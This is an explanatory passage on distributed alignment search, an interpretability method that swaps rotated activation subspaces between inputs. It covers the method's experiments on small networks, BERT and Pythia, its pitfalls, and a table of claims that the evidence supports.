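To test whether $h_1$ stores $p$, we can run the network on $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and replace $h_1$ with its value for $p = 1$, $q = 1$, which is 0.60. If $h_1$ stored $p$, the answer would become "true". But the sum is only $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the two values back by 20 degrees separates $p$ from $q$, and swapping the first rotated coordinate then gives the right answer, "true".

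DAS learns a suitable rotation for larger networks:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether two objects are equal.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
3. Rotate both sets of activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer when the variable takes its value from the source.
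5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to increase the agreement, without changing the network.

The share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If $P$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the swap replaces the base activations with

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top P R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Rotating the axes within those $k$ coordinates does not change $R^\top P R$, so DAS identifies a subspace by its causal role but does not determine the axes inside it.

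Geiger and colleagues tested a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately. A search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%, where chance was about 50%. Both results are the best of three attempts, measured on the training data.

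A second experiment, on a BERT model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, shows how a causal result can mislead. DAS found 256 dimensions that seemed to represent, with 100% accuracy, whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words, and the researchers had interpreted this as the relation between them.

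DAS can also find a causal role that the network never learned. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights and found no effect in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with flexible non-linear maps and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. If the activations preserve all the information about the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's variables itself.

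In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore makes the result more informative, but it requires assuming that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

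Another criticism is that one network can fit several algorithms. Makelov and colleagues also warned in 2024 that interventions on subspaces can create interpretability illusions, though other researchers dispute this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with swaps that produce activations outside the network's normal range. If two factors are always equal in real data, swapping only one creates a combination the network has never processed, so its response may not show how it normally works. Researchers continue to build on DAS. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing and improving such explanations.

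### Wording that fits the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A rotation fits well on held-out inputs | "The runs share much of their geometry" | "The runs learned the same factors" |
| A factor has matches in independent runs, well above the baselines | "This training recipe repeatedly finds this direction in these data" | "This is a natural unit of the model" |
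| People or a language model can recognize its examples | "The factor has a recognizable pattern" | "The factor represents trees" |
| The description predicts its values on new labeled inputs | "The factor tracks trees in these data" | "The model uses trees to classify images" |
| Ablation has a larger effect than a matched control | "The factor affects this output on these inputs" | "The factor explains the model's behavior" |
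| Swapping a linear subspace works on new inputs and fails in random networks | "This subspace plays the proposed role in these tests" | "The network runs this algorithm and no other" |

Each claim about a factor needs its own evidence, so a factor that passes an ablation test still needs to be compared across seeds before anyone calls it stable. For SAE features and other factors found within one trained model, researchers should also state whether the seeds changed the model or only the SAE.

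Negative results need equally careful wording. A report can accurately say that the HRD feature's average similarity to its matches in two other runs was below 0.5, but not that the feature is noise. If an ablation shows no effect, the report should give the smallest effect the test could have detected, because the model may use the factor only on rare inputs or have another way to produce the same output.
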